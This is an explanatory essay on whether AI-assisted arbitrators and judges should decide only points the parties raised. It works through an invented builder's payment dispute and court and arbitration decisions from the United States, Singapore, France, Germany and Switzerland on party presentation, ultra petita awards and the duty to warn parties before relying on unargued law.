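# Should AI arbitrators decide only what the parties raised, or the whole dispute?

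## The parts of a dispute and who can raise them

When the parties to a legal dispute cannot settle it, they take it to a judge or an arbitrator, who may now use an AI system to sort the papers or draft the decision. The decision-maker works from a file that holds each side's written case and the documents the parties handed in, such as the contract, letters and invoices. The file often supports points that no party argued. For example, the contract might contain a deadline that would have won the case for a side that never mentioned it. Such a deadline is an unraised point, which means a claim, defence, fact, legal argument or remedy that the file supports but no party has put forward. Lawyers have disagreed since the Middle Ages about what a judge may do with an unraised point, and the rules still differ between legal systems. The same question now arises for AI systems that decide disputes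 or help to decide them.

### Courts, arbitrators and procedure

A court gets its authority from statute, so it doesn't need the defendant's consent, and the legislature can tell the judge to look into matters that both parties would rather leave alone. An arbitrator's authority comes from a private agreement between the parties, usually a clause in their contract, and without that agreement the arbitrator has no power over anybody. When the parties have agreed to arbitrate, the arbitrator's decision, called the award, binds them much as a judgment would. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, describes consent as one of the main pillars of arbitration. A case goes to the AI Arbitrator only if both sides agree, and a human arbitrator issues the final award.

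A decision-maker's remit is the set of questions it is authorised to decide in a given case. A decision that exceeds the remit by granting more than a party asked for, or something different, is *ultra petita*, and one that falls short of it by leaving part of the request undecided is *infra petita*. The legal scholar Lemos (2013) points out in *Constraints on the search space of arguments* that states that signed the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards, might refuse to recognise an award with either defect, so the winner could lose the benefit of it.

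In adversarial procedure, the parties gather the evidence and make the arguments, and the decision-maker chooses between them. In inquisitorial procedure, the decision-maker investigates the facts and issues. For private disputes about money, the usual division between adversarial common-law countries, such as England and the United States, and inquisitorial continental Europe is misleading. According to the commentary in ELI-UNIDROIT's *Model European Rules of Civil Procedure*, a model code that the European Law Institute and the intergovernmental body UNIDROIT wrote for legislatures to draw on, courts in nearly all of Europe leave it to the parties to introduce the facts. Courts that have wider powers to investigate seldom use them. So for facts, at least, continental systems also start from something close to party presentation, the principle that the parties frame the issues and the court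 decides only those. Much of the disagreement between systems is about the exceptions, namely when a court has the power to raise a point that no party has raised (an own-motion power) and when it has a duty to.

Disputes may be triaged, or sorted by type, urgency, route or likely outcome, before anyone decides them. A triage tool makes no ruling, but a claim that reaches the judge labelled "likely to fail" is in a worse position than one without that label, and the tool may have based the label on something the other side never argued.

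### The builder's file

An invented case, under an invented local law, makes the possibilities easier to compare. A builder claims $60,000 in unpaid invoices. The owner asks for the claim to fail and counterclaims $15,000 for defects in the work. The parties argue about the invoices and the defects and about nothing else. The file also shows three things that neither of them mentions:

- (a) The invoices add up to $72,000. Nothing in the file explains the missing $12,000. The builder may have made a mistake in addition, or may have let one invoice go.
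- (b) The contract sets a deadline for giving notice of a payment claim, and a builder who misses it loses the claim. This builder missed it. The owner never invokes the deadline.
- (c) The builder's licence had lapsed before the work began. Local law bars an unlicensed builder from recovering payment.

Suppose that each side proves everything it alleges. The outcome then depends entirely on which of the extra points the decision-maker uses.

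| Unraised point used | Builder recovers | Owner recovers | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $60,000 | $15,000 | Owner pays $45,000 |
| (a) Invoice total | $72,000 | $15,000 | Owner pays $57,000 |
| (b) Missed deadline | $0 | $15,000 | Builder pays $15,000 |
| (c) Lapsed licence | $0 | $15,000 | Builder pays $15,000 |

Either the deadline or the licence changes the result by $60,000, four times what the owner is asking for. Some points in the file help the builder and others help the owner, so letting a decision-maker use all of them does not favour one side by design.

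A party can also have a reason for keeping quiet. The owner may have told the builder on the phone not to worry about the deadline, or may want the builder to come back and fix the roof. The file would look the same if the owner had not read the contract.

### Five layers

The builder's three points belong to different parts of the dispute, and the law treats those parts differently. Five layers are worth separating:

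- The remedy is what a party asks the decision-maker to grant, such as a sum of money or an order to repair.
- The claim or defence is the legal entitlement behind the request, or the reason for refusing it.
- The facts are what happened.
- A legal argument connects a rule of law to the facts.
- The authority is the statute or earlier case that a party cites in support of the argument.

AI researchers have used similar divisions. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model assistant for human judges that breaks a dispute into facts, points of disagreement, arguments and each party's specific demands. The assistant then assesses which party is stronger overall, whether to accept each demand, and whether each argument is strong or weak. *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the issues in Chinese civil cases into issues of law, issues of fact, mixed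 issues of law and fact, and issues of procedure. Within the legal and mixed issues, it separates the elements of a claim (such as whether there was fault and whether it caused the loss) from the legal consequences and from defences, which can prevent a right from arising, extinguish it or block it for a time.

In their data, legal experts marked 1,303 disputed issues in 430 cases, about three per case and never more than seven. About 80% were issues of law and 11% were issues of fact. When a case has so few issues, an added one can easily decide the case, as the licence would for the builder.

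The invoice total is initially a fact, but awarding $72,000 based on it would change the remedy. The missed deadline is a defence. The lapsed licence is harder to classify. The owner could have pleaded it as a defence, but the bar comes from local law rather than the contract, so a judge might equally treat it as part of the law that governs any builder's claim, whether or not the owner raises it. The classification matters because most legal systems hold the decision-maker more tightly to the parties' remedies and claims than to their legal arguments.

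The European model code shows the gradient. On remedies, the court must decide only on the relief claimed. ELI-UNIDROIT explain in the commentary that a court may grant part of what a party asked for, but may not grant something different, or grant more even if the underlying law would allow it. This rule settles the question of the $72,000. The claims and defences in the pleadings, which are the formal written statements of each side's case, then fix the scope of the dispute.

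The court has a little more freedom with facts. The parties must introduce them, but the court may consider a fact already in the file that nobody specifically addressed, as long as it bears on a claim or defence and the parties have had a chance to respond. The commentary's example is a police report on the traffic accident in dispute. The builder's licence record would be a similar document.

The opposite rule applies to the law itself, and the court *must* find the correct legal basis for its decision, whatever the parties argued. This is the idea behind the maxim *iura novit curia*, "the court knows the law". Common-law courts have followed it less, generally deciding on the law as the parties pleaded it, though ELI-UNIDROIT note that in recent years they have been more willing to add their own research.

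Authorities are the least controversial part of a dispute for a judge to raise. If a judge may supply a rule that nobody argued, adding a case about a rule that both sides argued is a small step. Commercial software can already find such cases. The judicial version of the tool described in Thomson Reuters' *Analyze briefs and memos with Litigation Document Analyzer* takes up to six documents from a single matter and lists highly relevant cases that both sides left out.

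The remedy should be the tightest layer and the law one of the loosest, mainly because the right to payment belongs to the builder, who can enforce it, settle it or drop it, while the licensing law belongs to neither party. ELI-UNIDROIT base the rule that only a party can start a case on this autonomy over private rights. Facts fall somewhere between the remedy and the law. The commentary acknowledges that control over one's rights does not strictly entail control over the facts. Party control of the facts is only a better fit with it, since people who may settle a dispute on any terms they like should also be able to agree on what happened.

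The model code excludes arbitration. For arbitrators, Lemos puts the question in a compact form. On a given item, one party claims *x* on grounds *X*, the other claims *y* on grounds *Y*, and the arbitrator decides *z* on grounds *Z*. There are then four possible limits:

1. The conclusion and the grounds must both come from the same party, so the arbitrator picks either *x* with *X* or *y* with *Y*.
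2. Only the grounds must come from a party.
3. Only the conclusion must come from a party, so *z* is *x* or *y* but *Z* may be new.
4. Neither has to.

Lemos concludes that the third limit is the right default, except on matters of public law, which arbitrators may raise after consulting the parties. Lemos bases this partly on a review of published awards made under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Lemos describes the review as brief, and it shows what arbitrators have done more than how often they do it.

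In the builder's case, *x* is "the owner owes $60,000" and *y* is "the claim fails". An award of $72,000 is neither, so it is excluded, as it was under the European code. But the missed deadline is a new ground for *y*, which the third limit allows. Under the European code, on a natural reading, the same deadline is a defence that nobody pleaded, so it falls outside the dispute. Both schemes are strict about outcomes and relaxed about legal reasoning, but they differ over a defence, which has elements of both.

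### Four responses to an unraised point

A decision-maker, human or AI, that has noticed the lapsed licence can ignore it, rely on it without telling the parties, raise it with them, or refer it to a human.

If the arbitrator ignores the licence record, the builder gets the $45,000 net and the local licensing law has no effect on the case. But anyone who has seen the record cannot easily judge the rest of the evidence as though they had not.

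Silent use means that the licence affects the outcome and the parties never learn of it. An award might reject the builder's claim because of the missing licence but give another reason, such as a lack of detail in the invoices. More subtly, a decision-maker might think less of the builder for having no licence and so resolve each close question about the defects against the builder. Both are examples of hidden influence, in which an unraised point affects the outcome but the written reasons do not show it. ELI-UNIDROIT's *The European Rules of Civil Procedure* (2021), the short text of the same model code, rules this out by barring courts from basing a decision on issues that the parties had no opportunity to address.

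Putting the point to the parties, or notice and comment, means telling both of them about the licence and letting them answer before the arbitrator relies on it. The builder might then produce a renewal certificate that was missing from the file. But giving notice is itself a kind of help. If the arbitrator writes to the parties about a missed deadline, the owner will almost certainly invoke it, and the builder will see that the arbitrator supplied the winning argument.

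Unlike the other responses, referral to a human makes sense only for an AI system or a junior official. It passes the choice to the human, who then knows about the licence and still has to decide whether to ignore it, use it or disclose it.

A decision-maker need not treat every point the same way. It could ignore the invoice total, because the builder decides how much to claim, and still ask both sides about the licence.

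### What AI changes

Until recently, many unraised points went unnoticed because finding them took too much work. A busy judge reads what the parties point to and may never add up the invoices. The European model code relies on this openly. ELI-UNIDROIT argue that courts conducting their own factual inquiries would need investigative powers and staff, which would make resolving disputes very expensive, and that parties who want to win usually bring enough evidence anyway. The argument about cost still has force for facts outside the file, since someone has to visit the site or find the witness, but it has lost most of its force for facts inside the file. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich, 2026), a practising lawyer's assessment, describes AI that reads both sides' papers, analyses the legal issues and drafts a ruling, and that can analyse a motion in minutes rather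 than hours or days. A model that reads every page of the builder's file and can apply both licensing and contract law may well find all three points on its first pass. It may also report points that are not there, for example by misreading the expiry date on the licence, and Ehrlich warns that the time pressure that leads courts to adopt AI also leaves them little time to check its work.

In 2013 Lemos recommended that online dispute resolution systems stick to the arguments the parties had made, partly because a wider search was computationally out of reach. Lemos thought a machine could not generate new premises automatically without some new apparatus for the purpose. Language models are such an apparatus, so a system will now keep to the parties' arguments only if someone chooses that limit and builds it in. Lemos's second reason for the limit does not depend on the technology. Parties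 can foresee the result better when the decision can rest only on what they argued, and if they agree to that limit in advance, it is hard to call it unfair.

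## Rules that hold the decision-maker to the parties' case

Federal courts in the United States follow the principle of party presentation, which means they keep to the parties' arguments even when no agreement between the parties requires it. Four Supreme Court decisions since 2008 illustrate the principle. In each case, a court of appeals, which sits between the trial courts and the Supreme Court, had decided something nobody had asked it to decide.

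### Four appeals that went too far

*Greenlaw v. United States* is the hardest of the four to accept, because the appeals court was right about the sentencing law. A jury convicted Michael Greenlaw of seven drug and gun offences, two of which involved carrying guns. The second gun conviction carried a statutory minimum of 25 years, but the trial judge mistakenly applied a 10-year minimum and sentenced him to 442 months in total. Greenlaw appealed, arguing that the total should be 15 years. The government did not appeal. It mentioned the judge's mistake only to answer the argument that the sentence was too long, and it asked the court to leave the sentence alone. The Eighth Circuit rejected all of Greenlaw's arguments and then, on its own initiative, ordered the trial court to add the missing 15 years, which brought the total to 622 months.

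Under the cross-appeal rule, an appeals court cannot change a judgment to benefit a party that did not appeal. The Supreme Court (2008) applied that rule to throw out the 15-year increase in Greenlaw's sentence. Congress had let a few senior Justice Department officials choose whether to seek a longer sentence on appeal, and judges who added the years on their own would take that choice away. The Court was also concerned that defendants have warning. A defendant who knows that the government has appealed can weigh the risk, or offer to drop his appeal if the government drops its own. Greenlaw had no reason to expect that his own appeal could lengthen his sentence.

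The Court had followed the same rule in 1865, in *Chittenden v. Brewster*. The appellants there complained that an award in their favour was too small. Under an earlier decision, they clearly had no right to any award, but their opponent had not appealed, so the Court let them keep the money. Justice Alito, who dissented in *Greenlaw*, thought this approach too rigid. He argued that courts had made the cross-appeal rule and could make exceptions to it, and he saw no reason why a court that may raise a new argument should have less freedom to correct an error.

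A court can also go too far by inviting outsiders to argue a different case. The defendant in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) was an immigration consultant who had collected more than $3.3 million from clients for applications she knew had missed the deadline. Prosecutors charged her under a law against encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. She argued that the law did not cover her conduct, and that if it did, it was too vague and violated her own rights to speak and to petition the government. After hearing argument on those points, the Ninth Circuit asked three organisations to brief a question she had never raised: whether the law was overbroad, meaning that it would punish too much lawful speech by other people. The court gave the organisations 20 minutes of argument and her lawyer 10, then struck the law down as overbroad.

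The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that judgment. By then her lawyer had adopted the overbreadth argument, but the Court gave this no weight, since a lawyer can hardly turn down an argument that the judges have suggested. When the case went back, the Ninth Circuit, which had ruled for her on the added issue, considered only her own arguments and affirmed her conviction, according to a later Supreme Court opinion that the law firm Rieders Travis quotes.

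In the two most recent reversals, the Supreme Court overturned decisions of the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and some neighbouring states, without hearing oral argument. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), a juror in Jeremiah Sweeney's Maryland murder trial visited the crime scene and told the other jurors about it. The judge dismissed that juror, and the remaining eleven convicted Sweeney. He later asked a federal court to overturn the conviction on the sole ground that his lawyer should have had the other jurors questioned. A federal court could accept that claim only if every fair-minded judge would agree that every reasonable lawyer would have acted differently.

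The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial for Sweeney without ruling on his claim about his lawyer. It found that failures by the juror, the trial judge and the lawyer had together denied him an impartial jury and the right to confront the witnesses against him. The Supreme Court reversed because Sweeney had never made this broader claim and the State had never had a chance to answer it. The Court sent the case back for a ruling on the claim about the lawyer.

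In the Supreme Court's *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* (2026), the added question was much closer to the one the parties had argued. The association challenged a rule that immigration judges must get approval before giving public speeches about their work. A federal statute sends most workplace complaints by federal employees to a specialised board rather than the trial courts. The association accepted this but argued that the statute did not cover its complaint. The trial court disagreed and dismissed the case.

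The Fourth Circuit also held that the statute covered the complaint. But the board had lost its quorum, and the government was contesting its members' protection from dismissal, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to determine whether the statute still worked as Congress had intended. The Supreme Court reversed because the association had argued that the statute did not cover its own claims, and the Fourth Circuit had turned this into an argument that the statute might not cover anyone's, without hearing either side on it. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Barrett, added that the Fourth Circuit was wrong on the law, because a statute keeps its meaning when conditions change.

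### What a court may still raise

In *Sineneng-Smith*, the Supreme Court called the principle "supple, not ironclad". Judges may, for example, correct a party's obvious miscalculation of a time limit, unless the party knowingly gave up the point. They also have some freedom to recast the filings of people without a lawyer.

Jurisdiction is a larger exception. A court must make sure it has power over a case, whatever the parties say. In *John R. Sand & Gravel v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that judges in the Court of Federal Claims must check whether a claim against the government is late, even if the government has waived the point (SCOTUSblog, 2008). The builder's deadline is different because it is a private contract term that the owner can choose not to enforce.

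Federal criminal procedure also has a plain-error rule, which lets a court consider an obvious error affecting a person's substantial rights even if nobody raised it. The Eighth Circuit relied on this rule when it lengthened Greenlaw's sentence. The Supreme Court answered that it had used the rule only to help defendants who had sought its review, and never to leave the party seeking review worse off.

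The most important exception for a decision-maker with a wide knowledge of law comes from *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services* (1991). Kamen owned shares in a mutual fund and sued the fund's investment adviser on the fund's behalf. A shareholder normally has to ask the directors to sue first, but Kamen argued that asking would have been futile. The appeals court adopted a new federal rule that futility was no excuse. It refused to consider the law of Maryland, where the fund was incorporated and futility was an excuse, because Kamen had not mentioned Maryland law until her reply brief. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that once an issue is properly before a court, the judges may go beyond the parties' legal theories and determine the governing law themselves.

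Two years later, the Supreme Court went further in *United States Nat. Bank of Ore. v. Independent Ins. Agents of America*. The parties disputed whether a banking regulator had properly relied on a section of a statute, but not whether that section was still in force. The Court held that judges could raise the second question anyway, because a court that applies a law can also conclude that the law no longer exists.

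*Kamen* is hard to reconcile with *Margolin*. If the issue in *Margolin* was whether the statute kept the association out of the trial court, the Fourth Circuit had only found another legal argument on an issue already before it, which *Kamen* allows. The Supreme Court defined the issue more narrowly, as whether the statute covered this particular complaint, and under that definition the Fourth Circuit had raised a new issue. The *Margolin* opinion does not mention *Kamen* or give a general method for choosing between the two definitions. The association's concession and the lack of notice to either side were probably enough to decide the case.

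The same problem arises in the builder's case. If the issue is whether the owner owes the builder money, the licensing law is part of the law governing that issue, and a judge following *Kamen* could apply it. If the issue is whether the builder did the work on the invoices, the licence is a new issue. An instruction to an AI arbitrator to "stay within the issues" therefore gives very little guidance unless someone also decides how broadly to state them.

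### When the Supreme Court raised the point itself

A month after *Clark*, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) on a point that both sides had abandoned. President Trump had called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard to protect federal officers and buildings in and around Chicago, relying on a statute that allows this when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The trial judge barred the move and read "regular forces" to mean the military. Illinois had argued in that court that the phrase meant civilian federal officers, which was also the government's view, and did not defend the judge's reading on appeal.

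Martin Lederman, a law professor, then filed a friend-of-the-court brief arguing for the military reading, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment*. On 29 October, the Supreme Court directed both sides to address that reading in briefs (*Order List*, 2025). Illinois then adopted it, and in December the Court accepted it as probably correct. On that reading, the president needs legal authority to use the military to execute the laws before he can call up the Guard under this statute. The government had not identified any such authority, and the Court left the bar on deployment in place.

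Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that Illinois had given up the argument three times over. He wrote that if the Court doubted the reading both sides shared, it should have assumed for the sake of argument that the reading was correct and decided the rest of the dispute on that basis. The Court has often done this. The technique lets a judge decide the parties' dispute without endorsing a legal premise that may be wrong.

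The majority answered briefly that the trial judge had addressed the point, even though the parties' first briefs had not. *Kamen* and the banking case support a fuller answer. The whole dispute was about what one statute allowed, and the meaning of a phrase in that statute is a legal question within a live issue, even if the parties agree on it. This shows that the Court could raise the point, but it is weaker support for the view that the Court needed to do so in an urgent application with no oral argument. Justice Kavanaugh accepted the military reading but would have decided only on the narrower ground that the president had not yet made the finding the statute required. He would have wanted more briefing, and possibly a hearing, before reaching the broader questions.

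In *Party presentation*, a column published between *Clark* and *Trump v. Illinois*, Little argues that the justices apply the principle selectively. *Clark* gives no constitutional or statutory source for it and ignores the exceptions. The Court often tells parties to brief new questions. Little also points out that Alito wanted to trust the appeals courts' discretion in *Greenlaw*, where it had hurt a defendant, but wrote nothing in *Clark*, where it had helped a prisoner. Some of the Court's landmark rulings rest on points that no party raised, including *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), which barred illegally seized evidence from state trials.

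Alito's vote in *Trump v. Illinois* fits Little's suspicion, since a strict rule would have helped the administration. Other votes fit it less well. Justice Stevens, one of the Court's liberals, joined the *Greenlaw* dissent, and no justice recorded a dissent in *Clark*. Notice explains most of the outcomes better. The appeals courts in *Greenlaw*, *Clark* and *Margolin* gave the losing side no proper chance to answer the new point, while the parties in *Trump v. Illinois* had two rounds of briefs. *Sineneng-Smith* doesn't fit this explanation, because the Ninth Circuit did let the parties respond. The Supreme Court objected there that the judges had replaced the defendant's case with one of their own. In an addendum, it listed its own recent orders for extra briefing, many of them about jurisdiction or clarifying what the parties had already argued, and maintained that none resembled the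 Ninth Circuit's.

Little agrees that the Fourth Circuit should have heard from the State before ordering a new trial for Sweeney, and he favours a presumption against courts raising new points. But he wants to keep an exception for miscarriages of justice, because lawyers differ in skill and resources, and a strict rule penalises clients for what their lawyers miss. This argument seems stronger than the one about Alito's votes, and it applies with more force to small disputes, where a party may have no lawyer.

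In *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court*, the law firm Morrison & Foerster asks whether a court should be stricter or looser about keeping to the parties' arguments when a proceeding is short. Judges who go beyond those arguments get less help from short briefs, which favours strictness. But parties with little time and space are more likely to miss something important, which favours letting the judges fill the gap. A $60,000 dispute arbitrated on documents alone presents the same choice.

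### Awards that grant too much or too little

These cases govern federal judges, so an arbitrator could ignore all of them. Courts enforce the limits of an arbitrator's remit after the award is made, by setting it aside or refusing to enforce it. The rules deal more fully with awards that go beyond what the parties requested (*ultra petita*) than with awards that leave some of their requests undecided (*infra petita*). The table includes a German rule for court judgments because it states the ban on granting more than the parties requested most plainly.

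| Rule | Where it applies | Too much | Too little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Convention, art. V(1)(c) | Enforcing a foreign award | A court may refuse to enforce decisions on matters beyond the scope of what the parties submitted | No mention |
| UNCITRAL Model Law, art. 34(2)(a)(iii) | Challenging an award at the arbitration's legal seat | A court may set aside decisions on matters beyond that scope | No mention, but under art. 33 a party can ask the arbitrators for an additional award |
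| US Federal Arbitration Act, s. 10(a)(4) | Challenging an award in a US court | A court may vacate the award if the arbitrators "exceeded their powers" | A court may vacate if they used their powers so imperfectly that they made no final and definite award on the subject |
| English Arbitration Act 1996, s. 68 | Challenging an award made in England, Wales or Northern Ireland | A party may complain that the arbitrators exceeded their powers | A party may complain that they failed to deal with all the issues put to them |
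| German Code of Civil Procedure (ZPO), s. 308 | Judgments of German courts | A court may not award a party anything it did not request, including interest | No mention, but s. 321 provides for a supplementary judgment |

Many countries, including Singapore and Germany, have based their arbitration statutes on the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template from the United Nations' trade law commission. The Model Law's wording on excess closely follows the Convention's. Lemos warned that states might refuse to recognise an award for either excess or omission, but the text of article V(1)(c) of the Convention supports refusal only for excess. A party complaining of an omission would need another ground, such as having had no chance to present its case.

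If arbitrators decide something the parties did not submit, the rest of the award usually stands. Under the Convention and the Model Law, a court may keep the decisions on submitted matters and drop the others if it can separate them. Section 11 of the Federal Arbitration Act similarly lets American courts modify an award on a matter that nobody submitted. English judges intervene under section 68 only if the irregularity has caused or will cause substantial injustice, and they must send the award back to the arbitrators unless that would be inappropriate. If the complaint is that the parties never submitted the matter to arbitration, English law treats it as a question of jurisdiction under section 67.

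These grounds are narrow, and according to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that parties who want the Act's expedited review cannot add to them. So parties who want to confine an arbitrator to the arguments they raise have to say so in the arbitration agreement. A decision on an unraised point would then at least arguably exceed the arbitrator's powers, whereas an ordinary mistake of law would not.

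### A late defence in Singapore

In *CAJ and another v CAI and another appeal* (2021), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a defence first raised after the hearing. Two contractors had built a plant for making polycrystalline silicon. Compressors in its hydrogen unit vibrated too much and were still doing so on the contractual completion date. The owner then instructed the contractors to repair them piecemeal. The owner's side claimed liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance by the contract) for 144 days of delay.

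The contractors pleaded two defences. They said they had finished on time, since the vibrations did not really affect the plant. They also said the owner had caused any delay by its instruction about the repairs, and so had waived its right to damages or could not fairly insist on it. The contract offered a third defence in General Condition 40, which extended the completion date if the owner had held up the work. The contractors did not plead it, and first raised it in their written closing submissions, after an eight-day hearing. The owner objected that nobody had pleaded the defence or questioned a witness about it, and argued briefly that it would fail anyway.

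The three arbitrators found 99 days of delay and rejected both pleaded defences. But they accepted the new defence and extended the deadline by 25 days, which left 74 days of damages to pay. They reasoned that the owner's side had been able to respond in its closing submissions and that the contractors could rely on the evidence already given. According to Wang, a lawyer who wrote a note on the case, the extension was worth about S$20 million, or roughly S$800,000 a day.

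In *CAI v CAJ and another* (2021), the owner's side asked the Singapore High Court to remove only the extension. The judge did so, and the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the decision on two grounds.

The first ground was excess of jurisdiction. In Singapore, the pleadings mainly determine what the parties have submitted to the arbitrators. The judges were willing to read the pleadings and lists of issues generously, to include points that arise naturally from what the parties wrote. But General Condition 40 depended on separate facts. The contractors would have had to show what the owner did, how it delayed them, what extension was fair, and that they had made reasonable efforts to limit the delay. They also had to give notice of the claim soon after the problem arose.

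The contractors argued that the clause fell within the dispute because it affected the amount of damages. The court replied that almost any defence affects the amount of damages, so pleadings would limit nothing if this argument were accepted. The contractors should have applied to amend their defence. If the arbitrators had agreed, the other side could have asked for documents, called new witnesses and recalled old ones.

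The second ground was a breach of natural justice, which requires basic fairness, including a real chance to answer the other side's case. A few paragraphs in a closing submission did not give the owner's side that chance, because it could no longer bring evidence. The arbitrators had also relied on their own "experience" in choosing 25 days, without explaining what it was. The judges were baffled by the choice because the award linked the 25 days to a finding that the contractors were about 25% to blame, when on that reasoning the contractors should have been excused for the other 75%. An AI arbitrator that estimated a fair extension from construction disputes in its training data would be open to the same complaint about unexplained experience.

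The court ordered that the award read 99 days. It did not send the extension back to the arbitrators, because that question had never been theirs to decide. The judges noted that only about 20% of applications to set aside awards had succeeded in Singapore over the previous 20 years, and that an ordinary error of fact or law is not enough to set an award aside.

The Singapore Court of Appeal discussed earlier cases that had different outcomes and help to show what falls inside the dispute. In *AKN v ALC* (2015), buyers claimed damages and argued the claim as one for lost profits, but the arbitrators treated it as one for the lost chance of making profits. They had jurisdiction to do so because the claim for damages was broad enough to include it, although the other side could still complain about lack of notice. In *JVL Agro Industries v Agritrade* (2016), most of the arbitrators relied on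 an exception to a rule of evidence, though the party the exception helped had never invoked it. The judge held that they had acted within their jurisdiction but unfairly, and sent the award back so that they could consider hearing the parties on the point. As in *Kamen*, a new legal argument on a live issue falls inside the dispute, but in Singapore a new defence that needs its own facts does not.

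The court cited *BSM v BSN* (2019) as an example of an award that left something out. The arbitrators had let the claimants amend their case, and the respondent had asked for the costs it wasted as a result, but the award did not deal with those costs. The judge sent that question back to the arbitrators instead of setting the award aside. An omission is easier to repair than an excess because the parties have already given the arbitrators authority over the missing point.

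### Whether the builder can have $72,000

The builder asked for $60,000, but the file holds invoices for $72,000. Under the German rule, a judge could not add the $12,000 even if it was obviously due. If an arbitrator added it in a Model Law country, the owner could ask a court to set that part aside, and the court would very probably separate it from the rest. That would leave the builder with $60,000, less the counterclaim.

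American law is less clear than *Greenlaw* suggests. Greenlaw's case resembles the builder's because judges improved the position of a party that had not asked for it, but the cross-appeal rule applies only to appeals. At trial, under rule 54(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, judges should grant the relief a party is entitled to even if its pleadings did not demand it, unless the other side has defaulted. A trial judge who had heard evidence on all the invoices could therefore award more than the builder first claimed. But in this file nobody has argued about the missing $12,000. The owner may have paid it in cash, or the builder may have written it off, and a judge who awarded it would be deciding that question without hearing from either of them. Party presentation therefore counts against awarding the $72,000 here, even if rule 54(c) would allow a larger award in other cases.

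The wording of the claim also matters. If the builder had asked for "all sums due under the invoices, currently $60,000", an arbitrator in Singapore could compare it with the broad claim for damages in *AKN* and conclude that the extra money was within the dispute. The arbitrator would still have to hear the owner on the point. If the builder had claimed "$60,000" and nothing more, the arbitrator could not reach that conclusion.

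The builder can usually solve the problem by amending the claim. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, which governed the Singapore arbitration, a party needs the arbitrators' permission to bring a new claim outside the agreed terms of reference. The Singapore Court of Appeal noted that some commentators do not count an increase to an existing claim as a new claim. But the builder has to make the change. The Model Law lets arbitrators correct errors of computation in their own award, but this power does not cover an error of addition in the builder's claim.

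An award of $60,000 is not *infra petita* either, because the builder never asked for a decision on the $12,000 of invoices it leaves undecided. But if the arbitrator forgot the owner's $15,000 counterclaim, the award would be *infra petita*, and the owner could ask for an additional award.

Comparing an award's total with the amount requested does not always show whether the arbitrator went beyond the claims. Suppose the file contains six invoices of $12,000 each, the builder deliberately claims on only five, and the owner proves that the builder never did the work on one of those five. The correct award on the invoices is $48,000. An arbitrator who adds up all six invoices and subtracts the bad one would award $60,000. That matches the builder's request, but it includes $12,000 for the invoice the builder left out.

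## Points nobody argued, and the duty to tell the parties

An arbitrator who cannot award the builder more than $60,000 may still be free to decide the claim on a rule of law that neither side cited. The traditional justification is the maxim *iura novit curia*, which arbitration lawyers adapt as *iura novit arbiter*, "the arbitrator knows the law". The maxim settles whether an arbitrator can use the rule, but not whether the arbitrator must tell the parties first. Several awards have failed because the arbitrators did not tell them.

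### A power to supply the law

The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries and British territories, compared the two main legal traditions in *Gol v MatlinPatterson* (2022). Civil-law countries, such as France and Brazil, have a maxim in which the judge tells the parties, "give me the facts and I will give you the law". English judges keep closer to the parties' legal arguments and should let the parties address any new point of law before relying on it.

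For arbitration, the judges drew on a comparative study of 15 countries, edited by Ferrari and Cordero-Moss. In general, arbitrators may develop their own legal reasoning instead of just choosing between the two sides' arguments. They must let the parties comment on new facts and, to a large extent, on new remedies. Countries differ on new legal theories. In some, including Brazil, arbitrators generally do not have to announce them.

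In France, article 12 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to decide by the applicable rules of law and to classify the facts correctly, whatever label the parties used. In 2007 the full bench of France's highest civil court limited this obligation. Judges must correct a wrong label but, special rules aside, need not change the legal basis of a claim, according to a passage from the ruling quoted by L'Autre Prépa, a site for law students. The parties can also expressly agree to limit the judge to the legal points they have chosen, if the rights at stake are theirs to give up.

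Under Article 16, as the Cour de cassation (2024) restated it, judges may not base a decision on a legal point they raised themselves unless they first invite the parties to comment on it. The text makes no exception for points the judge considers obvious.

Section 139 of the German Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to discuss the facts and the law with the parties, and to prompt them to fill gaps in their statements, name their evidence and make suitable applications. If a party has evidently overlooked a point, or thought it unimportant, the judge may rest the decision on it only after drawing attention to it, unless the point concerns a side claim such as interest. The same applies to a point the judge sees differently from both parties. Judges must give these hints as early as possible and record them in the file, which is the only accepted proof that they gave them.

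Swiss law gives the parties less protection. In *4A_400/2008* (2009), the main authority here, the Swiss Federal Tribunal explained that the right to be heard mostly concerns facts. Arbitrators need to consult the parties about the law only if they intend to rely on a rule that nobody mentioned and whose relevance the parties could not have suspected. The court applies this exception sparingly because a losing party could claim surprise to get the merits reheard.

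### When a new point becomes a surprise

In the Swiss case, a Brazilian footballer had given a Spanish agent and two others the exclusive right to negotiate for him in Europe, and then signed for a Portuguese club. The agent claimed 5% of the player's salary but could not prove that he had helped bring about the deal. He relied on a Swiss precedent under which an exclusivity clause can make that proof unnecessary.

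The Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected this argument because a Swiss statute on job placement voids clauses that stop a jobseeker from using another agency. Neither party had mentioned the statute, and it plainly did not apply, since it covers only agencies that operate from Switzerland. The Swiss Federal Tribunal annulled the award. The agent could have pointed out the arbitrators' mistake if they had asked him, but after the award he had no way to get a court to correct the mistake itself.

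Arbitrators have good reason to be more careful than judges about points of law that nobody argued. A party can usually appeal if a judge misreads a statute. An arbitrator's error of law generally stands, so the parties' comments before the award may be the only check on it.

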